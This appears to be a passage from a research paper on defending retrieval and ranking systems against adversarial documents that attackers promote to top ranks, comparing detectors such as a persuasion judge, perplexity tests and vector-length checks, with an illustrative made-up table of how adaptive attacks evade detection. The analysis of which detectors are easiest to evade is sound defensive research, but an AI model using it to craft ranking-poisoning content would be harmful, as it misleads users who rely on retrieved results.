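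Adapting to a defense can also slow an attacker down, whether or not it lowers the document's rank. Adapting to the re-ranker raised SilentRetrieval's time per document from 15 to 42 minutes, which might deter someone promoting thousands of pages but probably not someone targeting one valuable query.

Even a large loss of rank can be worth it for the attacker. Take a made-up test with 1,000 documents per attack:

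| | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Would reach the top ten without the detector | 600 | 250 |
| Flagged among those | 570 | 25 |
| Reach the top ten undetected | 30 | 225 |

When this attacker tries to evade the detector, it loses more than half of its top-ten placements, but 7.5 times as many placements go undetected. That loss is a good reason to use a detector only if the number in the bottom row stays low.

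The length test in *SCI-Defense* shows how two detectors can complement each other. The trimmed attacks were weaker, but most of them evaded the persuasion judge. At its strict threshold, the full detector left 15% to 19% of trimmed attacks in the top three, almost the same as with no detector. A looser threshold made evasion harder, cutting the figure for one version of the trimmed attack from 17.5% to 5.4%, but it also raised the share of honest sellers' text that was flagged from 1.2% to 2.5%.

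Comparing perplexity with vector length suggests why some tests are harder to evade. High perplexity is a side effect of some attacks, and a better writing method can remove it with little loss of rank. A long vector directly raises the score on retrievers that use the inner product, so an attacker who shortens it loses much of the benefit. Tests that target what raises a document's rank should therefore be the hardest to evade without losing rank. They are also the most likely to harm relevant pages, as vector clipping and the classifiers that take the query as input both did, because relevant pages rank highly for some of the same reasons.
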